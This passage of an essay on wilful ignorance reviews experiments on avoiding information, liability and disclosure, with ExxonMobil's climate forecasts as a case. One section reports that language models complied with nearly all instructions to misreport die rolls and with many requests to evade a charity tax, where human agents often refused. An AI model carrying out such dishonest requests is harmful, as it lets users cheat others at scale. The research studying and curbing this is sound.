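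*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined the results of experiments of this kind, with 6,531 participants in total. In these experiments, 40% of participants avoided information they could easily have had, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when the experimenters provided it.

The share of participants who stay ignorant varies widely between studies. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) covers 14 of the published studies, in which between 16% and 73% of participants stayed ignorant, and 45% did overall. It also reports experiments that found no such effect, including some with Norwegian participants and some in which people had reason to trust each other. Some participants may stay ignorant because they aren't paying attention or haven't thought ahead, so these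 percentages probably overstate how many people avoid the information on purpose.

### Why a callous person would not avoid the information

A purely selfish chooser takes A whichever column applies. Learning the partner's payoff neither helps nor harms her, so she has no reason to avoid it. She might not bother to click, but she would never pay to stay ignorant, and she would still choose A if somebody told her the partner's payoff.

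Suppose a chooser gives her partner's payoff a weight of *w*. If she knows that their interests conflict, A is worth 6 + *w* to her and B is worth 5 + 5*w*, so she chooses B if *w* is above 1/4. If she doesn't know, her partner gets 3 on average either way, so A is worth 6 + 3*w* and B is worth 5 + 3*w*. Even a perfect altruist should therefore choose A if she can't find out which column applies, which helps to explain why ignorance is a good excuse. But an altruist who can find out for free should do so. With a *w* of 1, the information is worth 1.5 to her, because it lets her choose B when their interests conflict.

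Neither kind of person explains the results. About 26% of the choosers with full information acted selfishly, while 44% of those who had to click for it didn't click. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least 18% of the second group would have chosen B if someone had told them the truth, but preferred not to ask.

We can explain their behaviour if they dislike *knowingly* treating someone unfairly. Suppose a chooser doesn't care about her partner's payoff, but would feel guilty if she took $6 knowing that it left the partner with $1. If the guilt is as bad as losing $2, she chooses B and gets $5 when she knows that their interests conflict, and chooses A and gets $6 when she knows that they agree. She therefore gets $5.50 on average if she looks. If she doesn't look, she can choose A and get $6 without guilt, so she would pay up to 50 cents to avoid finding out.

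This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because the knowledge itself makes one outcome worse, as the plot summary did with the crime novel. The British Psychological Society, summarising the research by Vu and colleagues, reports that in some studies 20% to 40% of participants said they would pay to avoid learning about harm to others.

A chooser might want to look fair to other people or to feel fair herself. The choices in Larson and Capra's experiment favour the second explanation, since nobody could tell which folder a person had opened. When asked to guess the choosers' motives, one of the partners suggested that they wanted "to remain blind to what they are doing to the other person".

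Wilful ignorance is a sign of at least a weak conscience. The landowner who doesn't care about her neighbours could read a full report on the quarry's effects without discomfort, and the coherent Caligula would enjoy it. Someone who avoids reading such a report may still be open to persuasion, because he expects the facts to bother him.

### Giving instructions to a machine

People can also distance themselves from wrongdoing by asking someone else to do it. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine acts for them. Each participant privately saw the results of ten die rolls and earned one cent for every point reported. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or used one of three methods to tell a machine how to report them.

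| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls personally | about 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

In a second study, people could choose whether to delegate, and those who did were about as honest as in the first. To cheat by writing rules, a participant had to spell out the lie, for example by telling the machine to report a 6 after rolling a 1. With the dial, a participant could just ask for profit and leave the method to the machine. The dial let participants avoid thinking about the lie, much as an unopened folder let choosers avoid thinking about their partner. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because honesty also fell when people had to write explicit rules, which Köbis and colleagues hadn't expected.

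In a later experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and an AI language model. There was no clear evidence that they asked the machines to cheat more often than they asked the humans. But when the instructions asked for as much cheating as possible, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79%, while human agents often refused, even though refusing cost them money.

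The researchers found a similar difference in a tax game, in which participants reported their earnings and paid the Red Cross 35% of what they declared, so lying took money from the charity. The models complied with about 60% of the requests to declare nothing. Across the two games, human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully. In the tax game, people also asked machines for slightly more dishonesty, telling them to declare 82.9% of the income on average, compared with 85.0% for human agents.

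All four models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The stakes in the die-roll game were only a few cents. But the comparison with human agents matters for anyone worried about callous employers, because a manager who wants to falsify his company's accounts usually needs other people's help, and some of them will refuse. If he can give the work to a machine that nearly always obeys, he can do more harm without becoming more callous.

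### Liability

One way to make an informed choice serve other people is to make the chooser pay for the harm, as the charge on the factory owner's discharges did. Liability in court can have the same effect, but this depends on whether the law holds people responsible for all the harm they cause or only for harm they knew about.

Suppose a firm earns 3 from selling a product that has a 30% chance of harming its customers by 10 in total. A free test would show with certainty whether the product is harmful.

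| Rule | Firm's expected payoff without the test | Firm's expected payoff with the test |
|---|---|---|
| It pays for all harm | 3 − 0.3 × 10 = 0 | 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 |
| It pays only for harm it knew about | 3 | 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 |

If the firm has to pay for all harm, it tests the product and sells it only if it is safe. If it has to pay only for harm it knew about, it would give up as much as 0.9 to avoid the test. It then sells the product untested, and its customers lose 3 on average. Here a purely selfish agent does have a reason to stay ignorant, because knowing about the harm would make it liable. A court could remove that reason by treating the firm as if it knew whatever a reasonable test would have shown.

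People often judge one another in line with this second rule. Grossman and Hua cite an experiment in which choosers who stayed ignorant could still escape some of the blame for an unfair outcome. They also report that a third party who might inform or punish the chooser can affect how many people avoid information, although informers don't always deter people from avoiding it.

The lawsuits against ExxonMobil are weak evidence on whether liability improves conduct. Cities, counties and states have filed dozens of cases against the company and others since the memos came to light, too late to influence what Raymond said in 1999. *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s*, a news report, notes that the company defeated a New York case in 2019 that alleged it had misled people over climate change. Such cases could lead future executives to be more honest, or to commission less research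 that a court might later read.

Zou's study of American pollution monitors is better evidence for enforcement, because it suggests that people can't time their pollution to avoid a monitor that runs constantly.

### Disclosure

Disclosing information can mean making it available or bringing it to people's attention. A company that only makes its research available can still leave the public with a false impression of it. ExxonMobil's scientists published papers that other climate scientists could read and check, but most voters and customers would have been far more likely to hear a chief executive on television than to read a technical journal.

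The experiments on wilful ignorance also suggest that making information available isn't enough. Grossman and Hua describe an earlier study by Grossman in which the default strongly affected how many people stayed ignorant. The proportion was highest when people had to act to see the payoffs, lower when they had to choose whether to see them, and lowest when they saw them unless they opted out. Another experiment reduced avoidance by asking people about the information and the money on separate screens. But two versions of Grossman's earlier study that differed in the same way gave almost identical results, so no particular layout is guaranteed to work.

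Moral appeals have a mixed record. Labelling a selfish choice as corrupt or encouraging empathy with the partner made no difference in the studies that Grossman and Hua review. In *Combatting Willful Ignorance*, Vu suggests that heavy moralising may even backfire by threatening people's self-image, but says this needs more systematic testing. Vu recommends making the ethical option the default instead. Defaults have better support, but most of the evidence comes from experiments with small sums of money, and a company that stands to lose billions can afford to change the default back.

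### Who sets the aims and who builds the model

A more direct remedy is to let the people affected set a model's aim. If the neighbours had a say in the landowner's lease, the forecast that the quarry would leave them 4 worse off would count against the lease, however little she cared about them. The evidence for this remedy is much thinner than that for defaults. None of the experiments described here let the partner or the Red Cross set the aim.

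In the closest test, Köbis and colleagues added rules to the instructions given to language models. A general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness reduced cheating less than an explicit ban on misreporting the die rolls. The ban worked best when the researchers attached it to the end of the participant's own instructions. In the tax game, too, an explicit ban on the particular offence reduced cheating most. So someone other than the user can restrict what a model does for the user. But the researchers had to know in advance what kind of cheating to forbid, and writing a separate ban for every task would be laborious.

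If the people affected disagree, as they did about the weedkiller, somebody still has to combine their views. People not yet born can't attend the meeting. An official could represent them but may not care about them, and they can't complain.

Another arrangement is to keep the people who build a model separate from those who profit from its results. This is meant to stop decision-makers from pressuring modellers to change a forecast, as when a company asks for a doubtful tumour to be counted as benign. ExxonMobil's case offers mild support for this, because its scientists' projections were as accurate as those of independent researchers. The company's scientists often worked with academics and sometimes published in journals, which would have made the results harder to distort. But the study of their projections had no comparison group of more closely supervised scientists, so it can't show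 that these arrangements made the projections accurate.

Separation also doesn't control what happens after the scientists report. It might make matters worse, since a manager who never reads the report can tell himself that the details were someone else's job. Separation would probably work better if the modellers could publish their findings without the decision-maker's permission and someone outside the company had the power to act on them. The incentives this combination creates can justify it, but these studies didn't test it.

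As a simpler precaution for AI delegates, Köbis and colleagues suggest letting people do a task themselves if they prefer. After trying both, 74% of participants in the die-roll and tax experiments said they would rather do the task themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. The researchers also advise against interfaces that make it easy for users to claim they didn't know how the machine would interpret their instructions. Replacing the profit dial with explicit rules would follow that advice.

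### When information was enough

Accurate information is sometimes enough to get people to help others. In both the original experiment on moral wiggle room and the replication, about three-quarters of people who knew that option A would hurt their partner gave up a dollar to prevent it. Nobody threatened them, and in the replication nobody could identify them. The 15.6-point difference that Vu and colleagues found likewise measures how much good it does to give people information that some of them would otherwise have avoided.

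Information helped here because the choosers had some concern for fairness, the effect on the partner was clear, and helping cost little. Grossman and Hua report that people are also more willing to look at the information when fairness costs less. In the oil company's case, by contrast, the people at risk were scattered across the world, many weren't yet born, and taking the forecasts seriously could have threatened the company's main business.

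Ignorance can occasionally help other people too. Grossman and Hua mention experiments in which some participants avoided learning the payoffs so that they wouldn't be tempted to act selfishly. A person who has decided to share might reasonably prefer not to know how much she could gain by keeping everything. This kind of avoidance seems to be rare, and it often disappears when researchers slightly change the wording or the incentives.
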